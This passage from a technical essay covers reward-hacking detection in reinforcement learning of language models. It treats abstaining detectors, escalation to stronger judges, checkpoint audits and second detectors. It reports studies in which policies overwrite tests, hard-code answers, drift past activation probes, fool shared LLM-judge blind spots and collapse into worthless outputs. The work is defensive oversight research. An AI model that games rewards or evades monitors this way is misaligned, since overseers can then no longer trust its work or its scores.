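This is expected, because a cheat that survives screening keeps its full reward. Screening out 90% of cheats therefore slows the learning of cheating but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. A large enough penalty on the same 90% would remove it.

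Even when the researchers screened with the true labels, four of ten runs ended in reward hacking. They counted a rollout as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not also solve the problem. Screening removed every such rollout but left failed attempts to overwrite the tests, as well as correct solutions that also overwrote them. Those correct solutions earned full reward, so training could reinforce the overwriting along with the solution, and no penalty discouraged it.

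For that reason, the researchers later paired screening with a probe threshold loose enough to catch many of the attempts as well. This combination helped in the medical environment and slightly hurt in the biography environment. A designer who drops unjudged outputs faces the same problem if the remaining rollouts show the same habit as the ones the detector couldn't judge. Drift may also return if the designer keeps penalizing outputs that the detector confidently flags.

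### The bias from dropping

Dropping unjudged outputs also changes what the policy learns from. In *DUET*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) save computation by stopping rollouts that run long without reaching an answer. They point out that discarding these rollouts would remove the slowest and least confident cases from training, biasing learning toward problems that the policy already solves. Discarding unjudged outputs would similarly bias learning toward methods that the detector can already judge.

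They fix this by letting a random share ε of the long rollouts run to the end and multiplying the contribution of each by 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, one long rollout in ten finishes and counts ten times, so the average update is the same as if all ten had finished. The correction is exact when the baseline subtracted from the reward doesn't depend on the sampled outputs. It is approximate for GRPO, because GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of sampled outputs.

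The price is noisier updates. The average squared size of a rollout's contribution grows by at most

(share of long rollouts) × (1 − ε)/ε × (average squared size for long rollouts)

If a fifth of rollouts were unjudged but otherwise typical, keeping a tenth of the unjudged ones would multiply the average squared size by up to 2.8, and keeping half by up to 1.2. In the *DUET* runs, it never rose above 1.5 times its normal value. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with *DUET* solved 61.6% of a set of math problems, compared with 56.8% under GRPO. But *DUET* also changes how many rollouts each problem gets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reweighting.

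When *DUET* lets a long rollout finish, a program can check the answer and supply a reliable reward. But an unjudged output kept at random still has only its original reward R, so increasing its weight would just bring back free abstention. To correct the bias, the designer has to get a real verdict on the randomly kept outputs.

Falling back on the original reward can be safe in other settings. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long tasks, such as booking a flight, that a program checks at the end. It breaks the final check into parts, such as whether the flight fits the budget, traces each part to the actions responsible, and corrects those actions' advantages. When the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the verifier abstains and every action keeps the base advantage from the final reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 91.0% of simulated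 household tasks, compared with 72.8% under GRPO.

When *VICT* abstains, it loses only some detail, because the final reward was already trustworthy. With a misbehavior detector, the cheat exploits the final reward itself. Leaving the advantage unchanged in that case means setting κ to zero.

### How escalation works

Escalation replaces the missing verdict with a better one, in five steps:

1. When the detector abstains, the system puts the rollout in a queue, along with whatever the next judge will need, such as the agent's final files.
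2. A budget determines how many queued outputs the stronger judge reviews.
3. The stronger judge decides whether each of these outputs is misbehavior.
4. The output gets R if the judge clears it and R − λ if not, and GRPO computes the group's advantages from the completed rewards.
5. The designer adds the reviewed cases to the detector's training data and retrains it.

Suppose the stronger judge catches 95% of the unfamiliar cheats in the queue. The detector catches 2% of all cheats on its own and the judge catches another 76%, so the average reward for cheating falls from 0.98 to 0.22. Honest work earns about 0.4. Ignoring false alarms, the judge would have to catch more than 72.5% of the cheats in the queue for honest work to earn more than cheating.

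The next table assumes that the judge also wrongly flags 10% of the honest work it reviews. It counts each dropped output as earning the average reward of a mostly honest group.

| Average reward | κ = 0.83 | Dropped | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest work | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Unfamiliar honest method | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Unfamiliar cheat | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Confidently passed cheat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

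Of the three options, only escalation ranks the unfamiliar honest method above ordinary honest work and the unfamiliar cheat below it, because the judge adds information the detector didn't have. None of the options affects the cheat that the detector passes with high confidence.

#### When the budget doesn't cover the queue

If the judge can review only part of the queue, the outcome depends on what happens to the rest. Suppose the reviewed outputs are a random sample. If the unreviewed outputs keep their full reward, the judge has to review about 76% of the queue before the cheat earns less than honest work. If the designer drops them, about 36% is enough. With the correction from *DUET*, the judge can review a random tenth of the queue and count each reviewed output ten times. The update is then much noisier, but on average it is roughly the same as if the judge had reviewed everything.

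Training that goes well can also use more of the budget. While the policy does ordinary honest work, the detector abstains on 10% of its rollouts, or about 26 in a batch of 256. If the policy switches to the better but unfamiliar honest method, the abstention rate rises to 80%, or about 205 rollouts. Escalation rewards the new method, so the policy uses it more and the judge has more rollouts to review, until retraining teaches the detector to recognize it.

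Time is another constraint, since GRPO needs the reward before it can update the policy. A 400-step run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, or about a minute and a half per step on a single GPU. A person could not carefully review 26 coding solutions in that time. Human verdicts are therefore more useful for retraining the detector than for setting the current reward. A designer who relies on them would have to drop the queued outputs or pause training.

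### Evidence from cheap critics and expensive verifiers

The most direct evidence that escalation works during training comes from AI systems that do machine-learning research. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. The real verifier has to run the program, which takes a lot of compute, so they first asked the critic 16 times about each proposal. If at most three answers differed from the majority, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the proposal went to the real verifier.

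On a benchmark, this rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors while sending about 30% of the ideas for verification. The larger of the two critics judged 63% of ideas correctly. At that error rate, the rule would miss mistakes on about 11% of all ideas, or roughly one in six of those the critic judges alone.

Bai and colleagues then used the critics to train policies that propose ideas. Each training method had a budget of 10,000 real verifications. Verifying every idea used up the budget in about 40 steps. With the critic, only 36.3% of ideas needed verification, so the budget lasted about 110 steps. The resulting policies did better on a set of research tasks. The 9-billion-parameter policy scored 25.21 against 19.57, and the 35-billion-parameter policy scored 24.55 against 19.29. These comparisons leave out the compute used to run the critic 16 times per idea.

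The policies probably improved because they got more updates, not because escalation stopped them from fooling the critic. In a separate test, the larger policy trained only on the critic's verdicts and generally kept improving for up to 160 steps on two selected tasks. The critic predicts whether an idea is good, and fooling it may be harder than hiding cheating from a misbehavior detector. The experiment mainly supports using escalation to do less verification, and is weaker evidence that escalation prevents evasion.

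Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, escalate comparisons instead of single outputs. In their method, a small model predicts the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. With K responses in a group, the advantage of response i is its average difference from the others:

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

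A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. The small model judges the pairs it is confident about, and a reasoning model decides the rest by picking the better response or declaring a tie. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the reasoning model gave better results on preference benchmarks, and better trained policies, than sending the same number of pairs at random.

A strong judge can be much more accurate than a small model. On a hard benchmark that tests whether a model can judge content regardless of writing style, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 78.9% of the time.

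### What to send to the stronger judge

Xu and colleagues escalate a pair only when it is unlike the small model's training data, which they measure with a formula much like the last-layer uncertainty described earlier. They don't escalate pairs just because the two responses seem equally good, since people may disagree about those and a stronger judge would add little.

A close call about misbehavior is sometimes worth escalating, because someone may be able to get evidence the detector lacks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge lists the conditions the task requires and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It answers "success" if all are satisfied and "failure" if any is violated. Otherwise it answers "uncertain", and a second agent inspects the live computer to settle the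 open conditions, for example by opening a saved file. If the verdict is still "uncertain" after at most two inspections, the policy gets no reward, the same as for a failure.

Training the judge to decide what to check and when to stop mattered more than its size. Untrained judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4, agreed with the true outcome 68% to 70% of the time across three benchmarks. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74% and used 48% to 60% fewer inspection tokens than GPT-5.4 prompted with worked examples. Using this judge as the reward for training an agent raised task success by 3.2 percentage points overall and by 5.4 points on tasks involving several applications, which the agent hadn't trained on.

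Wang and colleagues found that inspecting the live computer changes the state the agent left behind, and that running the agent again might not reproduce that state. A queue that holds coding agents' outputs for a stronger judge should therefore store a snapshot of the whole environment, not just the transcript.

Their judge got its lowest training reward for staying undecided. This incentive makes sense when inspection can usually settle the question, but it would encourage guessing in a misbehavior judge that often can't find out whether misbehavior occurred.

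### Judges that can abstain as well

The stronger judge may also be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, arranged three language-model judges from cheapest to most expensive. Each gives a verdict only if it is confident enough, and otherwise passes the case to the next. They found that a judge's own probabilities, even GPT-4's, overestimated how often people would agree with it. They got better estimates by prompting each judge several times, with examples labeled by a different annotator each time, and averaging the results. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

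The method uses human labels to set each confidence threshold. Among cases where the judge's confidence is above a given threshold, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people and computes a 90% confidence upper limit on the true disagreement rate. For 20 disagreements in 200 cases, the limit is about 13%. The method starts with a strict threshold and loosens it as long as the limit stays within the user's target.

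In comparisons of chatbot answers, the target was 85% agreement with people, and GPT-4 alone agreed with them 78% of the time. The chain of judges met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the evaluations.

Even so, the chain gave a verdict on just 63% of the comparisons. The other 37% went through all three judges without one. Escalation reduces the number of unjudged outputs, but the designer still has to drop the rest or give them an abstention penalty. Some of these cases have no clear answer. In a related test, people agreed with one another 82% of the time on comparisons the judges abstained on and 90% on those they decided.

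The guarantee requires calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Jung and colleagues also calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But nobody had trained those chatbots to get past the judges, as reinforcement learning would.

### Confident errors never reach the queue

Sending a stronger judge the cases a detector is uncertain about may be the wrong way to stop a policy from exploiting the detector. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm using a classifier that estimates from a camera image the probability that the task is done. The arm's reward is the logarithm of that probability. To stop the policy from seeking positions that the classifier mistakes for success, the system regularly shows a person one image, asks whether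 it shows success, and retrains the classifier on the answer.

Asking about the images that the classifier rated most likely to be successes worked best, while asking about those it was least sure of did not work well. The policy learns to get high scores, so the false successes it exploits are among the high-scoring images. Uncertain images mostly taught the classifier about cases that the policy had no incentive to produce.

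Singh and colleagues combined the questions with an existing technique that trains the classifier to treat the policy's own images as failures. This table shows success rates over ten trials on a real robot.

| Task | Questions asked | Both methods | Questions only | Policy's images as failures only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
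| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The questions covered less than 0.5% of the robot's time steps, so a few well-chosen labels can make a big difference. However, one task failed completely with questions alone.

In a misbehavior detector, the equivalent of a false success is a cheat that the detector confidently passes. The detector doesn't abstain on it, so it never reaches the stronger judge. A designer could reserve part of the review budget for rollouts with a high reward and a very low misbehavior score. This would be less efficient than in the robot experiments, where real successes were rare at first and a high score was therefore suspicious. In a coding run, most rollouts that the detector confidently passes may be free of cheating.

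Deterring the cheat with penalties from such reviews would take many reviews. In the payoff example, the judge would have to review about 32% of the confidently passed cheats to push their average reward below that of honest work. The labels are more useful as training data, because a detector that learns to recognize the cheat can then penalize every instance of it.

### Retraining on reviewed cases

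Reviewed cases are a biased sample of rollouts. Suppose 5% of rollouts are unfamiliar cheats, and the detector abstains on 80% of them and on 10% of the honest work. Cheats then make up about 30% of the review queue. A detector retrained only on the queue would overestimate how common cheating is and flag too much honest work. The designer can correct this by adding a random sample of the rollouts that the detector judged itself and weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of review.

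How the detector learns from the new labels also matters. Bai and colleagues kept updating their critics during searches for better programs on four tasks, using only verifications that the search had already run. One method rewarded the critic for each correct prediction. The other trained the critic to match, word by word, the predictions of a copy of itself that was given the true scores. Learning from the copy led to better final programs than a frozen critic in all eight comparisons, while rewarding correct predictions did so in four.

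Bai and colleagues suggest that as the programs improved, successful changes became rarer, so a critic could often be right just by predicting failure. Similarly, if the share of cheating changes during training, a misbehavior detector can become more accurate on the latest cases by learning how common cheating has become, without getting better at recognizing it.

### When the stronger judge has the same blind spots

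Escalation helps only if the next judge can recognize what the detector couldn't. Wong and colleagues took outputs from three runs trained against one judge, Qwen3 235B, and gave them to three other judges that weren't used in the training. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the others' fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The 30% drop was for GLM 5.1, the better judge in the earlier comparison.

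The policies had found weaknesses that several language models share, so any of these judges would have done poorly at catching what the first one missed. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. In the payoff example, if the judge's catch rate on escalated cheats fell from 95% to 65%, the unfamiliar cheat would earn 0.46, once again more than honest work.

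A judge with different evidence is less likely to share the detector's errors. Bai and colleagues' verifier runs the program, and the judge in *VeriCUA* can have the saved file opened. For a coding agent, the judge could restore the original tests and run the solution against them. A persuasive comment in the code wouldn't change the result, but the result would be only as reliable as the tests. Where no such check exists, as with invented facts that no reference covers, the stronger judge has to work from much the same text as the detector.

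## Checking whether the policy is escaping the penalty

Some cheats will get past both the detector and the stronger judge, so a designer needs to measure how much the policy cheats during training. The detector's scores can't measure this, because they fall both when the policy cheats less and when it learns to evade the detector.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that policies with the same monitor score can behave very differently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on coding problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. That answer is available from the start, so they penalized the policy for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning. In all six runs with this kind of penalty, the median score at the end of training was zero, but three of the policies cheated in 88–94% of rollouts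 and the other three in 9–16%. Among the runs with one version of the penalty, the one with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

Zhou and Tao also tried an activation probe, which had an AUC of 0.775 in a test before training. But the test read the activations at the end of the code, while the training software read them after an additional question and answer. The probe's score there was around one in a billion from the first recorded step. The policy therefore received almost no penalty, and it cheated in at least 95% of rollouts in all three runs. A designer can catch this kind of mistake before training by running a few known cheats through the complete reward calculation.

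### Auditing a checkpoint

An audit labels some of the policy's current rollouts independently of the detector. At each checkpoint, the designer can:

1. Sample new rollouts, including some on tasks that the policy hasn't trained on.
2. Run the detector exactly as training runs it, and sort the rollouts into those it clears as honest, those it flags and those it leaves unjudged.
3. Draw a random sample from each group and have people or a reliable program label it without seeing the detector's verdicts.
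4. Scale the results for each group up to the group's full size, then calculate coverage, selective risk, AUC, the cheating rate and the rate of honest success.

Suppose the designer samples 1,000 rollouts and labels 450 of them:

| Detector's answer | Rollouts | Labeled | Cheats found | Estimated cheats in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 800 | 300 | 6 | 16 |
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
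| Unjudged | 150 | 100 | 30 | 45 |

Coverage is 85%. The detector cleared about 16 cheats and wrongly flagged 10 honest rollouts, so its selective risk is 26 out of 850, or 3.1%. The policy cheats in about 10% of rollouts. Without the scaling, the designer would estimate the cheating rate at 17%, because the audit labels a smaller share of the cleared rollouts than of the others.

The designer should weight the AUC the same way. GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so the designer should also calculate the AUC within tasks, using a separate sample with several rollouts per task. The two figures can differ a lot. When Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to judge whether submissions took a shortcut, its AUC was 0.92 over all pairs of rollouts but 0.79 over pairs from the same problem.

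Random sampling matters because any rule for choosing what to label can leave out a whole category of cheats. Jiang and colleagues at first counted some rollouts as honest without labeling them. A random sample of 1,000 of these contained 104 cheats, 99 of which were of a single kind that a minimum-length rule had excluded. The researchers then labeled all 4,292 rollouts of that kind and found that 95.5% were cheats. Here a filter had skipped the rollouts, whereas in training the detector would abstain on them, but a random sample would expose a cluster of cheats in the same way.

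Labelers make mistakes too, and these matter most when cheating is rare. A labeler who wrongly calls 1% of honest rollouts cheats will flag about three in an audit of 300, so someone should check each apparent cheat again. Language-model labelers can also be too lenient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves, so they overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against true answers, which hidden tests can partly supply for code.

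### How many rollouts to label

Suppose the labeler finds no cheats among n cleared rollouts. If the true share of cheats is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 rollouts with no cheats found, the bound is 0.99%. Finding one cheat would raise it to about 1.6%, and finding three would raise it to about 2.6%.

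This bound covers a single checkpoint. A designer who audits 20 checkpoints, each with a 5% chance of a wrong bound, could easily be wrong about at least one. Dividing the 5% by 20 gives at least 95% confidence that all the bounds hold. With no cheats among 300 rollouts at each checkpoint, the bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/300), or 1.98%. Bringing it back to 1% takes about 600 labels per checkpoint, or 12,000 in total.

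The bound limits the share of cleared rollouts that are cheats, not the share of cheats that the detector misses. If the detector clears 800 of 1,000 rollouts, a 1% bound allows eight undetected cheats, which could be most of the cheating if the policy cheats only ten times. The bound also assumes that the labeler recognizes every cheat. If the labeler catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

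One audit of this size will probably miss a cheat that has just appeared. If 0.1% of cleared rollouts are cheats, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. But training tends to make a successful cheat more common, so repeated audits are much more likely to catch it. If the share doubles between checkpoints, four audits at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% have a 99% chance of finding at least one cheat.

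These figures assume independent rollouts, but cheating often clusters by task. In one part of Jiang and colleagues' test data, three of 190 problems accounted for 80% of the successful cheats. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges also applies to rollouts on the same task. If the 300 rollouts come straight from training, with 16 per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, they give only about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 8%. Taking one rollout from each of 300 tasks avoids the problem.

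### Reading the measurements together

Most of these measurements are ambiguous individually, but combinations narrow down the explanation.

| Change since earlier checkpoints | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rises | The policy is moving toward unfamiliar outputs | Label more unjudged outputs, then refit the region of abstention |
| Abstention falls and selective risk rises | The policy has found cheats that the detector confidently clears | Label more cleared rollouts with high rewards |
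| Flags fall, and the detector catches fewer cheats in a fixed test set | The policy's representations have drifted | Score the same text with a frozen copy of the model |
| Cheating and honest success both fall | The penalties are too pessimistic | Check how much reward honest work loses, then lower κ or λ |
| Cheating falls and honest success holds or rises | Training is working | Continue the audits |

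Rising abstention can be a good sign, since the policy may have found a better honest method that the detector doesn't recognize. Labels on the outputs where the detector abstained show whether the policy has done this or found a new way to cheat.

Selective risk can rise because the policy cheats more often, even if it gets no better at evading the detector. Suppose a detector never abstains, misses 30% of cheats, and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. Its selective risk is 1.6% when the policy cheats 2% of the time and 6.8% when it cheats 20% of the time. The designer should therefore also track the share of judged cheats that the detector clears, which stays at 30% in this example.

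When training goes well, few cheats remain for testing the detector. Late in training, for example, Jiang and colleagues' best probe had an AUC of 0.94, with an uncertainty interval from 0.79 to 1.00. A fixed set of known cheats gives a steadier measurement, but it can't show whether the detector recognizes new kinds of cheating.

A policy can rarely cheat and still be useless. With the probe that led Jiang and colleagues' policy to submit empty solutions, no held-out attempt passed by cheating at step 360, but honest passes had fallen from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2%. An average can also hide a failed run. With their main activation probe, 22% of attempts across ten runs were honest passes at step 360, but one of those runs solved nothing.

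The collapse can also be sudden. In one run by Wong and colleagues, nearly all the flags were false alarms until around step 250, when correct solutions and penalties both dropped to zero. The policy had learned to give worthless answers that the detector didn't flag. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed in any way.

A designer should sort runs into three outcomes: cheating, collapsed and honest. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, Jiang and colleagues counted a run as cheating if it passed far more visible tests than hidden ones. By that measure alone, collapsed runs would have counted as honest, because a policy that passes no tests shows no difference between the two. Of ten runs without a penalty, seven cheated, two collapsed and one counted as honest, though it passed the visible test on only 8% of problems. Of ten with a penalty, two cheated, one collapsed and seven were honest.

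### What a second detector adds

A second detector not used in training can score every rollout and show which ones to label. Cundy and Gleave recommend such held-out monitoring to check whether a policy has adapted to the detector used in training.

After Jiang and colleagues' policy learned to evade the word-frequency detector, their activation probe, which that training hadn't used, flagged 96% of the cheats that detector missed. Two other text-based detectors also caught most of them. The one with seven features flagged 89% of the cheats and 17% of honest solutions, and the one with 22 features flagged 78% and 9%. The sample had 344 cheats and 1,233 honest solutions, so about four in ten of the seven-feature detector's flags would have been false alarms. That is acceptable if a flag only sends a rollout to a labeler, but a penalty based on those flags would punish too many honest solutions.

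The unused judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment were much less helpful, losing 30–34% of their accuracy compared with 43% for the judge used in training. With only three runs, the uncertainty intervals for the unused judges' losses ran from about 12% to about 51%, so it isn't clear that they lost less accuracy than the training judge.

The judges came from different developers, but they all read the same text with the same instructions. Jiang and colleagues' detectors used different evidence: word frequencies, the presence of expected outputs in the code, and the policy's activations. A policy can change its wording without changing its activations or whether the expected outputs appear in the code.

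Even a judge from a different company may add little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one dataset. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

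The errors of those leading models and smaller open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to the six large ones increased the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weaker model can be a useful second detector because it makes different mistakes, even if its verdict should count for less. Ten small judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the prompt style didn't make their errors less correlated on the main dataset.

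*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports similar results for a panel of nine, which was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These were fixed sets of items, whereas a policy that trains against one judge would favor the outputs that several judges get wrong.

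Using a probe on a different layer can help with drift. When Wong and colleagues penalized a probe on layer 22, drift also affected layer 18, but the probe on layer 9 showed none, and the probes on layers 27 and 35 gave slightly higher scores than before. But all five probes learned from the same examples, so they may make the same mistakes about which text counts as cheating, which is the weakness the policy exploited first.

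A designer can choose a second detector by measuring how many of the first detector's misses each candidate catches. Suppose the first detector misses 20% of cheats, and candidates A and B each catch 80% of cheats overall. If A catches 30% of the first detector's misses, 14% of all cheats escape both detectors. If B catches 75% of those misses, 5% of all cheats escape both.

The second detector also must not influence training decisions. If the designer restarts a run or discards a checkpoint whenever this detector raises an alarm, the surviving policies will tend to be ones it misses. Random labels provide a check on this.

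### Looking below the threshold

The distribution of a detector's scores can reveal evasion even when the policy stays under the threshold. Cundy and Gleave compared scores for replies to 100 prompts. The honest policy trained with the 95% detector had scores much like those of truthful replies in the dataset. The deceptive policy trained with the 57% detector had scores unlike those of either the truthful or the deceptive examples. Many of its replies scored between the truthful ones and the training threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught many of the lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

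Raised scores don't prove that a policy is deceptive. A policy trained with DPO also had clearly raised scores, although 85% of its replies were truthful. Lowering the threshold for that policy would have flagged many honest replies.

If the detector abstains, the designer can count the rollouts that score just below the abstention band, such as those between 0.05 and 0.1 when the band starts at 0.1. If their share has risen from 2% under the starting policy to 15%, the policy may have learned to stay just outside the band. Counting these rollouts requires no labels, and the designer can label a sample of them to find out whether they are cheats.

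### Runs that would isolate the effect of abstention

An audit shows whether a policy is cheating, but finding out whether abstention made a difference requires comparing runs that use the same tasks, starting model, detector and λ, and differ only in how they use the detector.

| Run | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| No detector | How much the policy cheats without a penalty |
| Detector that must always answer | What the ordinary penalty achieves |
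| Random abstention, with unjudged outputs dropped | Whether it matters which outputs the detector leaves unjudged |
| Abstention with κ = 0 | What withholding verdicts does when it costs the policy nothing |
| Abstention with κ above the calculated threshold | Whether a penalty deters unfamiliar cheating, and how much honest work it discourages |
| Abstention, with unjudged outputs dropped | Whether dropping protects honest work without rewarding cheats |
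| Abstention, with unjudged outputs escalated | What a stronger judge adds when the detector chooses the cases |

The random run should abstain on the same share of outputs as the detector. Abstention reduces the total penalty, and that alone can change how much a policy cheats or drifts.

Every run with a detector should also get the same number of verdicts from the stronger judge. In a run of 102,400 rollouts with 10% abstention, escalating every abstention would take about 10,000 verdicts. The other runs can apply theirs to randomly chosen rollouts and use those verdicts to set the reward. If abstention rises and the escalation run reaches its limit, the designer should drop the remaining outputs the detector abstained on instead of requesting more verdicts.

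Cundy and Gleave's setup shows why a detector must be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of labels. They consider 120,000 replies, half of them lies, and a detector that catches 80% of lies with a 1% false-positive rate. Training the detector and checking every flagged reply takes 54,600 labels. If the policy can't learn to fool the detector, the average reward is then −0.4 for a lie and 1 for the truth. Using the same number of labels to check random replies would cover 45.5% of them, and the average reward for a lie would be about 0.64. Both methods favor honesty, so comparing the detector with no checks at all would credit it with an effect that random checks could also produce.

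The detector's advantage is clearer when lies are rare and the dataset is large. With 2 million replies, 5% of them lies, the same method would need about 159,000 labels. Labeling that many replies at random would check only 8% of them, and lying would earn 1.76 on average, more than telling the truth. If the detector were used to select the replies to check, lying would still earn −0.4.

The comparison also needs enough repeated runs. Zhou and Tao point out that with three runs per method, even three cheating policies against none gives a p-value of 0.1 on a standard two-sided test. With ten runs each, nine against three gives about 0.02, but eight against three gives 0.07.

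Running seven setups ten times each would take about 560 to 840 GPU-hours in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. Because the loophole there is known, a program can label every rollout, so researchers could measure cheating directly without paying for a separate audit.
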